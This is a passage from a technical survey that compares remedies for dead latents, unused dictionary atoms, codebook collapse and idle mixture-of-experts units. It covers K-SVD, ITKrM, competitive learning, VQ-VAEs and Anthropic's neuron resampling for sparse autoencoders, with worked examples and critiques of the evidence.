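|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
| K-SVD, 256 | 0.0291 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
| K-SVD, 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |
| NSGK, 128 | 0.0250 | 0.0247 | 0.0206 | 0.0198 |
| NSGK, 256 | 0.0221 | 0.0226 | 0.0209 | 0.0176 |
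| NSGK, 512 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 | 0.0121 |

For K-SVD with 512 atoms, replacing unused atoms with random columns cut the error by 31%, replacing them with the worst-represented patch cut it by 52%, and bulk replacement cut it by 57%. AK-SVD and SGK gave results within about 3% of K-SVD's throughout.

Without replacement, going from 128 to 512 atoms lowered K-SVD's error by only 13%, compared with 43% with bulk replacement. K-SVD with 128 atoms and replacement even had a lower error than K-SVD with 512 atoms without it. Irofti doesn't report how many atoms were unused, but these figures suggest that most of the added capacity was wasted.

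NSGK was the exception, as it did much better than the others without replacement and some kinds of replacement made it worse. Replacing atoms with random columns raised its error slightly with 192 and 256 atoms, and replacing them with the worst patch during the update raised it by 7 to 9% with 384 and 512. Bulk replacement helped at every size. Irofti does not explain the pattern. One possibility is that NSGK relies on comparing the dictionary with its previous state, and that overwriting atoms in the middle of an update disrupts that comparison.

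Timing mattered less for the other three algorithms. Replacement during the update was slightly better with 128 atoms, and bulk replacement was better with 384 or 512. Results were mixed for the sizes in between.

The large gains warrant some caution because Irofti measured the error on the same patches used for training. When an algorithm copies the worst-represented patch into the dictionary, the error on that patch drops to zero even if the new atom is useless for other patches. With one atom for every patch, the training error would be zero even though the dictionary had learned nothing. With 512 atoms, Irofti had only four patches per atom, compared with about 25 in the K-SVD experiment on faces and 500 in the typical problem that Mairal and colleagues describe. Measuring the error on new patches would have shown how much of the improvement came from copying.

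The comparison also leaves out the common practice of Mairal and colleagues, which replaces unused atoms with random training vectors. Irofti's random atoms were freshly generated columns. A generated column in 64 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most patches, so pursuit seldom selects it, whereas a training vector resembles some of the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using real data and how much came from choosing the worst-represented vector. If most of it came from using real data, scikit-learn's rule, which requires less computation, would do nearly as well.

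### Learning replacements from the residuals

Another weakness of copying the worst-represented vector is that the vector may be an outlier. Pali and Schnass, in *Dictionary learning*, make this objection to the related idea of inserting the largest residual. When the data contain noise or outliers, the largest residuals probably come from them, so inserting one is little better than random replacement. They instead look for a direction that many residuals share.

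They work with an algorithm called ITKrM (iterative thresholding and K residual means). Its coding step selects, all at once, the $S$ atoms with the largest absolute inner products with the input. A TopK autoencoder with no biases and an encoder equal to the transpose of its decoder would select atoms the same way, except that it would rank them by signed inner products. ITKrM then fits the coefficients by least squares and moves each atom towards an average, over the inputs for which it was selected, of the part of the input that the other selected atoms don't account for.

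To see how ITKrM fails, Pali and Schnass generated data from a known dictionary of 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, with two atoms per vector. They ran the algorithm ten times from random starting points, and it found 46 of the atoms in four runs and 44 in the other six. The missing atoms came in pairs. For each pair, the learned dictionary contained one other atom twice and a single atom halfway between the missing two. In *Dictionary learning*, an earlier version of the work, Schnass sketches a proof that such dictionaries are stable, so further iterations don't repair them.

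An input that contains one missing atom, $p$, but not the other, $q$, uses the halfway atom, which leaves a residual along $p - q$. An input that contains $q$ but not $p$ leaves a residual in the opposite direction. Most other inputs leave almost no residual. The two errors in the previous section's two-latent example also point in opposite directions along one line.

Pali and Schnass therefore run a small dictionary learning problem on the residuals, approximating each residual with a single atom, and use the learned atoms as replacement candidates. When a candidate close to $p - q$ replaces the duplicate atom, it competes with the halfway atom for every input that contains $p$ or $q$. Any small imbalance makes one of them slightly better for $p$ and the other for $q$. The imbalance then grows with each iteration until the two atoms align with $p$ and $q$.

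A randomly drawn atom has far fewer useful inputs to learn from. In their analysis of noiseless data, thresholding can select it only when an input contains both $p$ and $q$, and it moves in a useful direction only if their coefficients have opposite signs. In their main experiment, with 192 atoms, six per input and 120,000 inputs per iteration, about 50 inputs per iteration would meet both conditions, while roughly 7,000 would leave a residual along $p - q$.

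The algorithm screens candidates before adding them to the dictionary. In the main experiment, it learns five candidates in each iteration and rejects any that lie too close to an existing atom. It ranks the rest by how many residuals they match, counting only matches stronger than noise would produce. When two atoms nearly coincide, it can merge them or delete the less used one before inserting a candidate.

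The main experiment used noisy 128-dimensional data, with 5% of the inputs replaced by pure noise. Averaged over 20 starting points, ITKrM without replacement still missed about 1% of the atoms, or two out of 192, after 100 iterations. Random replacement reduced this to about 0.1%, and with learned candidates ITKrM found every atom within 55 iterations. It also found them all with learned candidates when the number of atoms per input varied between four and eight.

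The candidates worked better, but random replacement alone removed about nine tenths of the failures, despite the theoretical case against it. Pali and Schnass did not test replacement with the worst-represented vector, so the experiment doesn't bear on their objection to outliers. They call random replacement the usual clean-up step and name K-SVD as an example, although the K-SVD paper recommends the worst-represented vector.

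Pali and Schnass had a rule for replacing unused atoms with leftover candidates, but it never took effect because no atoms went unused in their trials. Every atom they replaced nearly coincided with another. The experiment shows that residuals are a good source of new directions, but it provides no direct evidence about reviving atoms that no input uses.

### Removing atoms instead

An unused atom may also mean that the dictionary is too large. Pali and Schnass developed a version of ITKrM that chooses the dictionary's size itself by deleting and adding atoms separately instead of replacing them. They found that deleting only the atoms that were never used was not enough, because noise occasionally leads the coding step to select even a random atom. Ultralow-density latents in SAEs similarly fire now and then without being useful. The adaptive algorithm therefore counts a use only if the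 coefficient is clearly larger than noise would produce. It also exempts new atoms from this test for several iterations, because they need time to turn towards the data and would otherwise be deleted almost immediately.

Also in 2016, Irofti and Bogdan Dumitrescu developed a way to remove atoms. They added a penalty proportional to the length of each row of the coefficient matrix, which pushes entire rows to zero, and deleted the atoms whose rows became zero. In one test, they generated 2,000 vectors in 50 dimensions that lay in a four-dimensional subspace, and started with 100 atoms. The dictionary shrank to four atoms in fewer than ten iterations, with an error about 1% above that of an SVD. When half of the data entries were missing, this took about five iterations.

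## Had neural network researchers already met dead units?

Neural network researchers met dead units decades before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The units in their networks compete to respond to each input and learn by small updates, so the networks are closer to SAEs in that respect than the classical loop is.

### Units that never win

In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons, wanted one to sort patterns into two classes without a teacher. Eventually all the patterns ended up in the same class. The class with an early majority received most of the weight increases, which made the remaining patterns more likely to join it. Rosenblatt prevented this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

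Rumelhart and Zipser (1985), in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, recount this history and describe a similar failure in their own model. In competitive learning, a group of units receives the same input, and only the unit with the strongest response, the winner, changes its weights. Each input is a pattern of active and inactive lines. Each unit spreads a total weight of 1 over the lines, and its response is the sum of its weights on the active ones. When unit $j$ wins on a pattern with $n$ active lines, its weight on line $i$ changes by

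$$\Delta w_{ij} = g\left(\frac{c_i}{n} - w_{ij}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the line is active and 0 if not, and $g$ is the learning rate. The winner thus moves a fraction $g$ of the way towards the pattern. This is close to k-means with small steps, and choosing a single winner is the same as TopK with $k = 1$.

A unit that never wins a competition doesn't learn. Rumelhart and Zipser had to deal with this problem when they trained the model on letters drawn on a 7×14 grid. Many grid points were blank in every letter, so a unit that started with most of its weight on those points could lose every competition.

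One of their remedies, "leaky learning", applies the same rule to every unit but gives the losers a much smaller learning rate:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \begin{cases} g_w\left(c_i/n - w_{ij}\right) & \text{if unit } j \text{ wins} \\ g_l\left(c_i/n - w_{ij}\right) & \text{if unit } j \text{ loses} \end{cases} \qquad g_l \ll g_w$$

Each time a unit loses, it moves a fraction $g_l$ of its weight on the blank points to the active ones. Rumelhart and Zipser made $g_l$ about a tenth of $g_w$, the fraction used for the winner. With $g_l = 0.01$, half of that weight has moved after 69 losses. Eventually the unit wins some patterns and starts to learn normally.

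Like the later auxiliary losses for SAEs, leaky learning updates units that would otherwise get no update. But it moves them towards the input itself, whereas the SAE losses train them on the part of the input that the live latents fail to reconstruct. DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, objected that leaky learning pulls every unit towards the average of all the inputs.

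This pull gets worse as the number of units grows. If $N$ units win equally often, each unit loses $N - 1$ times for every win, so its losses carry $(N-1)\,g_l/g_w$ times the weight of its wins. With $g_l$ at a tenth of $g_w$, this ratio is 0.1 for two units, 1.4 for 15 units and about 100,000 for a million. Keeping the ratio at 0.1 with a million units would require $g_l$ to be a ten-millionth of $g_w$. If $g_w$ were 0.01, a dead unit would need about 700 million inputs to shed half of its wasted weight. Auxiliary loss terms for SAEs avoid the problem by acting only on latents that have stopped firing.

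### Handicapping the winners

Rumelhart and Zipser also tried giving each unit an adjustable threshold, an idea similar to one Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro had published in 1982. A unit lowers its threshold when it loses and raises it when it wins, so every unit eventually responds to something. The two remedies gave similar results, but Rumelhart and Zipser found thresholds harder to analyze and warned that they might distort learning.

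DeSieno developed the threshold idea into what he called a "conscience". His algorithm tracks how often each unit is the closest one to the input and gives the unit a bias $b_i$, which favors units that win less than their fair share, $1/N$, and handicaps those that win more. The unit with the smallest value of

$$\|w_i - x\|^2 - b_i$$

then moves towards the input.

DeSieno tested this with 15 units, all starting at 0.5, on random numbers between 0 and 1 that were densest near 0. With the conscience, the units won about equally often after 3,200 inputs. Without it, they were still poorly distributed after 32,000, and in shorter runs several units never won.

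He then removed all the data between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, only one unit crossed the gap, and it then won every input on the far side, which held about 69% of the remaining data by the formula for his distribution. With the conscience, the gap caused no difficulty.

In an SAE, the nearest equivalent would be to raise the encoder bias of latents that fire too rarely, but it is hard to decide what counts as too rare. DeSieno wanted every unit to win equally often. That goal doesn't suit SAE latents, and neither does the similar assumption behind K-SVD's replacement rule. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the latents' firing frequency is roughly normally distributed, so some latents fire many times more often than others. A conscience would push a latent for a rare topic to fire on unrelated text.

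### Unused codes in compression

A vector-quantized autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, compresses images or sound into a sequence of discrete symbols. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and the network replaces each vector $h$ with the nearest entry $e_k$ in a learned list, the codebook. The decoder rebuilds the input from these entries, or codes. Each code is in effect an atom whose coefficient is always 1. Training reduces $\|h - e_k\|^2$ only for the selected code, so a code that is never selected doesn't change.

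Dieleman and colleagues (2018) reported in *The challenge of realistic music generation* that part of the codebook often fell out of use on varied datasets, which led to poor reconstructions. They called this "codebook collapse" and said its cause was unclear, but noted that k-means can have a similar problem.

Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) met the same problem at OpenAI with *Jukebox*, a system that generates music and has three codebooks of 2,048 codes each. When a code's average usage falls below a threshold, the system replaces the code with a randomly chosen encoder output from the current batch, which they call a random restart. This is almost the same rule as the "common practice" that Mairal and colleagues described for dictionary learning in 2009, but with encoder outputs in place of training vectors.

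*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that periodic resets improved the reconstruction of photographs with both a single codebook and a hierarchy of codebooks. Its procedure counts how many vectors each code received over a recent window of batches and treats the code as inactive if the count stays below a threshold. A threshold of 2 worked best among those from 1 to 5.

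Random restarts are the neural network remedy closest to SAE resampling. A code is easier to restart than a latent because, like a classical atom, it has no separate encoder weights or bias to reset. Unlike the K-SVD rule, random restarts copy a vector regardless of how well the network already represents it.

*ESC* (2024), a paper on speech compression, cites Huh and colleagues' explanation that codes can also die because the encoder changes throughout training. The selected codes move with the encoder's outputs, while the unselected codes stay where they are. This reason doesn't apply to a standard SAE, because its training data come from a language model with fixed weights and so don't drift away from its latents.

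*ESC* lists several alternatives to random restarts. Some make the choice of code random or soft early in training, while another resets the codes to k-means centers every few epochs. These methods have not ended codebook collapse, which Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) still call persistent in *Beyond Stationarity*. They propose two remedies, both of which brought almost the whole codebook into use on a dataset of face images. One moves unselected codes along with the drift of the encoder. Like leaky learning, it updates codes that were not selected, but it is meant to keep them near the data instead of pulling them towards every input.

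### Dead hidden units at small k

Makhzani and Frey, who introduced the TopK rule, already used the word "dead" for hidden units that get no updates. They saw this as a risk when $k$ is small, such as 15 on images of handwritten digits. In the first few passes over the data, training assigns individual units to groups of images, much as k-means would. Later passes select and reinforce the same units, while the others get no gradient.

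Their remedy is to start training with $k = 100$, which is large enough to train all the units, then lower $k$ steadily to 15 over the first half of training and keep it there. If every unit were equally likely to be selected, each would get nearly seven times as many updates at the start as at $k = 15$. By the time only a few units are selected for each input, every unit should have learned something useful enough to be selected again.

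Mairal and colleagues had suggested the equivalent for an L1 penalty, starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it. DeSieno describes another kind of schedule, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen used in 1987. Hecht-Nielsen first blended each data vector with the same constant vector, so that all the inputs lay close together. During training, the inputs gradually separated and drew the units with them.

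A schedule can prevent deaths but cannot revive a unit that dies after the schedule ends. Makhzani and Frey don't report how many units were dead with or without their schedule. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) provides more recent evidence that small $k$ makes the problem worse. It describes k-sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a weather-forecasting network. Even with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, the autoencoders with smaller $k$ took much longer to bring their latents into use, and some never brought all of them into use.

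SAE trainers later adopted gradual schedules for the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues kept the TopK rule but used an auxiliary loss and tied initialization, not a schedule, to prevent dead latents.

Makhzani and Frey also describe an older penalty that could have kept units in use. Sparse networks from 2007 and 2009 penalized the difference between each hidden unit's average activity and a target, which discourages a unit from being active too rarely as well as too often. The penalty was meant to make units sparse over the dataset, but Makhzani and Frey objected that it did not guarantee a sparse code for each input. TopK does guarantee this, but nothing in it encourages every unit to be active at some point.

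### Experts with nothing to do

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. It comes closer to the structure of an SAE than the other precedents do, because it separates selection from output. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, compute a score for each expert from the input, add random noise, keep the $k$ highest scores, and turn these into gate values $G(x)_i$ that sum to 1. The layer's output is

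$$y = \sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. If each expert always returned the same vector, that vector would play the role of a decoder column, and the weights that compute the expert's score would play the role of an encoder row.

Shazeer and colleagues found that the layer tended to favor the same few experts on every input. The imbalance reinforces itself, because the favored experts train faster and are then selected even more often. They report that Eigen and colleagues (2013) described the same problem and limited it with a hard constraint early in training, and that Bengio and colleagues (2015) used a soft constraint on the average gate values.

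Their own solution adds two terms to the loss. One uses the "importance" of each expert, which is the sum of its gate values over a batch $X$:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = w_{\text{importance}} \cdot \mathrm{CV}\Big(\sum_{x \in X} G(x)\Big)^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the term is zero when all experts are equally important. If no input in the batch selects an expert, its gate values are all zero and its score gets no gradient from this term. The term can still lower the scores of dominant experts, so other experts are more likely to be selected once the noise is added.

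The other term evens out the number of inputs per expert. A count has no useful gradient, so Shazeer and colleagues replace it with the probability that an expert would be among the top $k$ if its noise were drawn again. For an expert with score $s_i$ before noise, this is

$$P(x, i) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - t_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the $k$-th highest noisy score among the other experts and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the noise. An unselected expert whose score lies one $\sigma_i$ below the cutoff still has a probability of 16%, and the loss can raise it. At five $\sigma_i$ below, the slope is about 160,000 times smaller, so this term works best on experts that have not fallen far behind. Training starts with all scores equal to zero, which makes the first selections purely random.

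Shazeer and colleagues tested the terms on a language model with 256 experts, four of them active at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Weight of importance term | Weight of load term | Test perplexity | CV of importance | Busiest expert's load, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 3.04 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 0.06 | 1.47 |
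| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 0.22 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 0.06 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 0.03 | 1.07 |

Either term alone was enough, and its exact weight hardly mattered. A CV of 3.04 is equivalent to 25 of the 256 experts sharing all the work equally while the others do nothing. Consistent with this, a model with only 32 experts and both terms reached a perplexity of 39.7 in a separate comparison, almost the same as a model with 256 experts and neither term. Irofti's K-SVD results showed a similar waste of capacity, but the perplexity here was measured on held-out text, so copying the training data cannot explain the gain.

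Load balancing has since become routine. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) lists many models that use a load-balancing loss, and *Robust Experts* (2025), which studies image classifiers, calls such a loss essential to prevent routing collapse.

Like AuxK, these losses add a term to the training objective to keep parts of the network from going unused. But they change only which experts the layer selects, and an idle expert has to learn its function from the inputs it then receives. They also aim for equal use, partly because the experts run on separate processors and an overloaded processor can run out of memory. SAE latents have no such constraint, and equal use would be unsuitable for them, as it would be under DeSieno's conscience.

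The table lists the earliest source found for each type of remedy, including those from dictionary learning.

| Remedy | Earliest source found |
|---|---|
| Adjust thresholds according to use | Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, 1982; as a "conscience", DeSieno, 1988 |
| Give losing units small updates | Rumelhart and Zipser, 1985 |
| Make the task harder gradually | Hecht-Nielsen, 1987; by lowering $k$, Makhzani and Frey, 2013 |
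| Overwrite unused units with data | Aharon and colleagues, 2006; for codebooks, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2020 |
| Add a loss on average activity | Lee and colleagues, 2007; for experts, Bengio and colleagues, 2015 |

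## What does neuron resampling do that atom replacement did not?

Neuron resampling, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2023, overwrites a dead latent's decoder column with a badly reconstructed input, much as K-SVD overwrites an unused atom. Most of its additional steps handle the encoder and the optimizer, which K-SVD doesn't have, and the large number of latents that may need replacing at once.

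### The procedure step by step

Bricken and colleagues trained each autoencoder for 1 million steps and resampled as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input $x$ with these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and make it the latent's decoder column.
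5. Point the latent's encoder row in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the state that the Adam optimizer has stored for every changed weight and bias.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$ and $\bar n$ is the average length of the live encoder rows, the rule is

$$p_i = \frac{\ell_i^2}{\sum_n \ell_n^2}, \qquad d_j = \frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad w_j = 0.2\,\bar n\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}, \qquad b_j = 0$$

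The window for counting a latent as dead is half the interval between checks, so a latent that gets a new direction at step 25,000 trains for 12,500 steps before the next window opens. Pali and Schnass gave their new atoms a similar grace period.

All four checks fall in the first tenth of the run, so a latent that dies after step 100,000 can recover only by chance. Bricken and colleagues do not explain why the checks stop there.

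### Why draw the inputs at random?

Suppose there are only three inputs, with losses 1, 2 and 4. K-SVD would always pick the third. Resampling picks each input with probability proportional to its squared loss. The squares are 1, 4 and 16, which sum to 21, so it picks the third input 76% of the time, the second 19% and the first 5%.

The K-SVD rule may well be better for a single replacement, but it fails when many latents die together. In the widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 131,072 latents, a death rate of just 5% would mean about 6,500 replacements at one check. If all of them received the single worst input, they would have the same encoder row, decoder column and bias. Identical latents fire together and receive identical gradients, so they would stay identical, and the 6,500 replacements would add only one distinct latent.

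Giving each latent a different input from the top of the list, as Irofti's bulk replacement did with image patches, avoids exact copies but not near-copies. Suppose 5,000 latents are dead and the dictionary lacks a feature that appears in 1% of the 819,200 inputs. Let the loss be 4 on those inputs and 1 on all the others. The missing feature then accounts for the 8,192 worst inputs, and every one of the 5,000 latents starts out on it. With random draws, the share that goes to this feature is

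$$\frac{0.01 \times 16}{0.01 \times 16 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 14\%$$

or about 700 latents. That is still far more than one feature needs, but the other 4,300 start somewhere else.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) cites Bricken and colleagues for resampling but describes a rule closer to K-SVD's. Every dead latent takes its direction from the input with the largest residual in the current batch of 256. In the paper's main architecture, each decoder column can use only a fixed random subset of the coordinates, such as 7 out of 512, so the same residual gives different columns to different latents. The paper also applies the rule to ordinary dense autoencoders, which have no such subsets. There, the rule as written would make all the latents revived at the same check identical.

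Random draws do not rule out copies either. Even if all the losses were equal, 5,000 independent draws from 819,200 inputs would produce about 15 pairs of latents with the same input, and unequal losses would produce more. The sample also has to grow with the dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in a later Anthropic autoencoder were alive. Replacing the other 22 million from 819,200 inputs would use each input about 27 times on average.

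### The resemblance to k-means++

Clustering has the same problem of placing many centers at once, and Arthur and Vassilvitskii's *k-means++* is a well-known solution. It chooses the starting centers for k-means one at a time from the data. It picks the first uniformly at random, then picks each later one with probability proportional to the point's squared distance from the nearest center already chosen. Points far from every current center are therefore likely to be chosen, but none is certain to be. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that, with these starting centers, the expected sum of squared distances from the data points to their nearest centers is at most $O(\log k)$ times the smallest sum possible with $k$ centers.

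In clustering, a point's squared distance from its center is its squared reconstruction error. If the loss in step 3 of resampling is also the squared error, then squaring it gives the fourth power of the distance, where k-means++ uses the second. (Bricken and colleagues do not say whether their loss for this step includes the L1 penalty.) The replacement rules then differ in the power to which they raise the loss:

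| Rule | Power of the loss | Chance of picking the third input |
|---|---|---|
| Random training vector | 0 | 33% |
| k-means++ | 1 | 57% |
| Neuron resampling | 2 | 76% |
| Worst-represented vector (K-SVD) | Infinite | 100% |

Bamas, Nagarajan and Svensson (2024), in *Analyzing Dα seeding for k-means*, study this choice for clustering, where $\alpha$ is the power to which the distance is raised. A larger $\alpha$ makes the next center more likely to fall in a cluster that has none yet, but also more likely to be an outlier. For equally large Gaussian clusters with equal variance, they prove that any fixed $\alpha$ above 2 keeps the expected k-means objective within a constant factor of the optimum, which k-means++ does not always do. They also cite an experiment by Balcan, Dick and White (2018) on images of handwritten digits, in which an $\alpha$ near 4 did significantly better than 2.

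So squaring the loss is reasonable by the standards of clustering. But the guarantees do not carry over, because clustering assigns each point to one center, while an SAE reconstructs an input by adding up several latents. A large loss may also mean only that the input is a long vector, since the squared error grows with the square of the length. An input twice as long as another, with the same fraction unexplained, has 4 times the loss and is 16 times as likely to be drawn.

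A bigger difference is how each draw affects the next. In k-means++, each new center lowers the distances of nearby points, so the next draw tends to land elsewhere, while resampling uses the same losses for all the draws at one check. In the example above, k-means++ would draw mostly from other points after a few centers had covered the missing feature, while resampling assigns 700 latents to it. Earlier draws affect resampling only at the next check, 25,000 steps later, when the losses reflect what the revived latents have learned.

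### Line by line against K-SVD

The table sets the two procedures side by side, with K-SVD's rules as Aharon and colleagues gave them in 2006.

| | K-SVD | Neuron resampling |
|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Atoms not used "enough", and near-duplicates | Latents that never fired in 12,500 steps |
| When | No stated schedule | Four fixed steps |
| How to measure the error | Without the atom about to go | With the current autoencoder |
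| Which data vector | The worst-represented one | A random one, weighted by squared loss |
| New column | The vector at length 1 | The vector at length 1 |
| Encoder row and bias | None | Same direction at 0.2 times the average length; zero bias |
| Optimizer state | None | Reset |

Neuron resampling and atom replacement both copy an input that the dictionary represents badly into a column, and they normalize it in the same way. They copy the whole input, including the parts that other columns already represent. They measure the error differently, but this has no effect because a latent that never fires contributes nothing to any reconstruction.

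K-SVD replaces any atom that is used too little, whereas resampling replaces only latents that never fired during the window. Resampling therefore leaves nearly all of the ultralow-density cluster in place. K-SVD's looser criterion could have replaced these latents, but it might also have replaced latents for rare topics. Mendoza-Smith's rule is closer to K-SVD's, as it replaces a latent that has fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 samples.

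Resampling also keeps near-duplicate latents, which is probably right for language models. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Their decoder columns were similar, but their encoder rows pointed in different directions. K-SVD's pruning rule compares only the columns, so it could have removed some of these latents even though they responded to different kinds of text.

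### Why the new latent starts quietly

In K-SVD, the next pursuit computes how much of a new atom to use. A resampled latent has no such search. Its encoder row immediately sets how strongly it fires on every input, and only later gradient steps can adjust the other latents, which were trained to reconstruct the data without it.

Take the input $x$ that supplied the new direction, with residual $r$ before the reset, and let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero. If the new encoder row has length $s$, the latent fires at strength $s\|x\|$ and adds $s\,x$ to the reconstruction. The squared error on this input changes by

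$$\|r - s x\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = -2s\,(x \cdot r) + s^2\|x\|^2$$

This is negative only if $x \cdot r > \frac{s}{2}\|x\|^2$. If the live encoder rows have an average length of 1, a new row of length 1 adds a second copy of the input, which helps only if the other latents left more than half of the input unexplained along its own direction. A new row of length 0.2 helps if they left more than a tenth unexplained.

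In the earlier example with two latents, the data are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, latent 1 reconstructs both as $(0.5, 0.5)$, and latent 2 is dead, so the total squared error is 1. Both inputs have the same loss, so resampling is equally likely to draw either. If it draws $(1,0)$, latent 2 gets the decoder column $(1, 0)$ and the encoder row $(0.28, 0)$, which is one-fifth as long as latent 1's encoder row $(1,1)$, whose length is 1.41. Latent 2 then fires only on $(1,0)$, whose reconstruction becomes $(0.78, 0.5)$, and the total error drops to 0.80. If latent 2's encoder row also had length 1.41, the reconstruction would be $(1.91, 0.5)$ and the total error would rise to 1.59.

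Training was stuck before the reset. Now gradient descent strengthens latent 2 on $(1,0)$, weakens latent 1 on the same input, and turns latent 1's decoder column towards $(0,1)$, so the two latents begin to divide the data between them.

Bricken and colleagues call the encoder and bias resets "crucial" because they make the new latent fire only weakly on inputs like the one it copies, which limits interference with the rest of the network. But a zero bias also lets the latent fire on every input that has a positive inner product with its encoder row. One such latent has little effect, but the small contributions of thousands add up.

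For a rough estimate, suppose $M$ revived latents point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, and the live encoder rows have length 1. About half of the revived latents fire on any given input $y$, and together they add about $0.1\,M/d$ times $y$ to its reconstruction. With $d = 512$, as in the activations that Bricken and colleagues used, about 5,000 revived latents would add an extra copy of every input. Real inputs resemble one another more than random directions do, so the true effect should be larger. This added output probably explains the spikes in the loss that Bricken and colleagues saw after resampling. It would also help explain why training diverged when they resampled too often, since each reset would disturb an autoencoder that had not yet recovered from the last one.

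### The same step under TopK

In a TopK autoencoder, only $k$ latents can contribute to each reconstruction, which limits how many resampled latents can act at once. But a resampled latent whose encoder row has a fifth of the usual length gives small pre-activations. If these never rank among the top $k$, the latent stays dead because TopK, rather than ReLU, sets its activation to zero.

Two recent TopK versions take opposite approaches to how strongly a revived latent starts. Mendoza-Smith's encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so a revived latent starts at full strength. The paper switches resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead, which also happens to avoid the largest mass resets. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) starts revived latents even weaker than Anthropic did, with an encoder row of length 0.1 and a zero bias.

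Both versions also replace the input with its residual. By the gradient formula derived earlier, a firing latent grows stronger only if its decoder column's inner product with the residual exceeds $\lambda/2$, or zero in TopK, which has no penalty. That inner product is largest when the column points along the residual. A column along the input gives a smaller one, about 55% of the maximum if 30% of the input's squared length is unexplained and the residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically gives about 4%. Anthropic's choice of the input's direction thus captures much of the benefit, though part of the new column duplicates what live latents already provide.

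*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* draws its inputs uniformly, without weighting them by loss. The choice of input may matter less when the direction comes from the residual, but a uniform draw can also pick an input whose residual is tiny and mostly noise, and the rule scales that residual to length 1 like any other.

### Does resetting Adam matter?

The concern about the optimizer came from earlier work by the same first author. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a Top-K layer on small photographs. They found that neurons died throughout training with Adam and RMSProp, a related optimizer, but not with plain gradient descent. They named the problem "stale momentum" and thought most of the damage came from the oversized updates, described earlier, that occur when a silent neuron fires again.

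Resampling resets Adam's running averages for the latent, which belong to its old direction. K-SVD has no such averages to reset because it recomputes each atom from the current data. The reset should make almost no difference for latents that are dead by Anthropic's test, because all their gradients have been exactly zero for 12,500 steps. With Adam's standard decay rates, a latent's average squared gradient has by then shrunk to about 1/270,000 of its former value, and its average gradient has shrunk much further.

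Even with the averages cleared, a revived latent takes an oversized first step, about three times the learning rate, unless Adam's step count also goes back to zero. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction fades as the step count grows. Bricken and colleagues do not say whether they reset the count. PyTorch, the library they used, keeps a single count for a whole weight matrix, so its standard Adam cannot restart the count for individual latents.

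The reset matters more with a shorter window, because 37% of the average squared gradient is left after 1,000 silent steps. If the old gradients were large, this remainder makes the revived latent learn too slowly.

### How good is the evidence?

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the denser, mostly interpretable cluster. It did better than both leaving dead latents alone and reinitializing them with PyTorch's default random weights, though they publish no figures for either comparison. They say they ran no rigorous ablations of their training methods, because they adopted the methods at different times and the methods can interact, so they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence.

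The comparison with random weights is the more informative of the two because it suggests that the new direction matters, not just the restart. But it changes the decoder's direction, the encoder's length, and how well the encoder matches the decoder all at once. Bricken and colleagues did not report a test against the classical rules, which would replace a dead latent with the worst-represented input or a uniformly random one. Irofti's comparison of replacement strategies also did not include random training vectors, so neither experiment shows whether weighting by the loss is worth the extra computation.

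Later reports also found that resampling generally helps. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) finds that resampling generally improved the recovery score, a measure of how well a language model works when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructions, though it tested only models with one to three layers. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps, with and without resampling after step 5,000. The run with resampling reached a lower final loss.

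Tang and colleagues interpret this as an escape from the partial minima in their theory. That fits the two-latent example, but the loss curves cannot confirm it, because reviving dead latents adds capacity, which should lower the loss whether or not training had reached a minimum. Comparing resampling with random reinitialization would have better tested their claim that resampling works by pointing latents towards what the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

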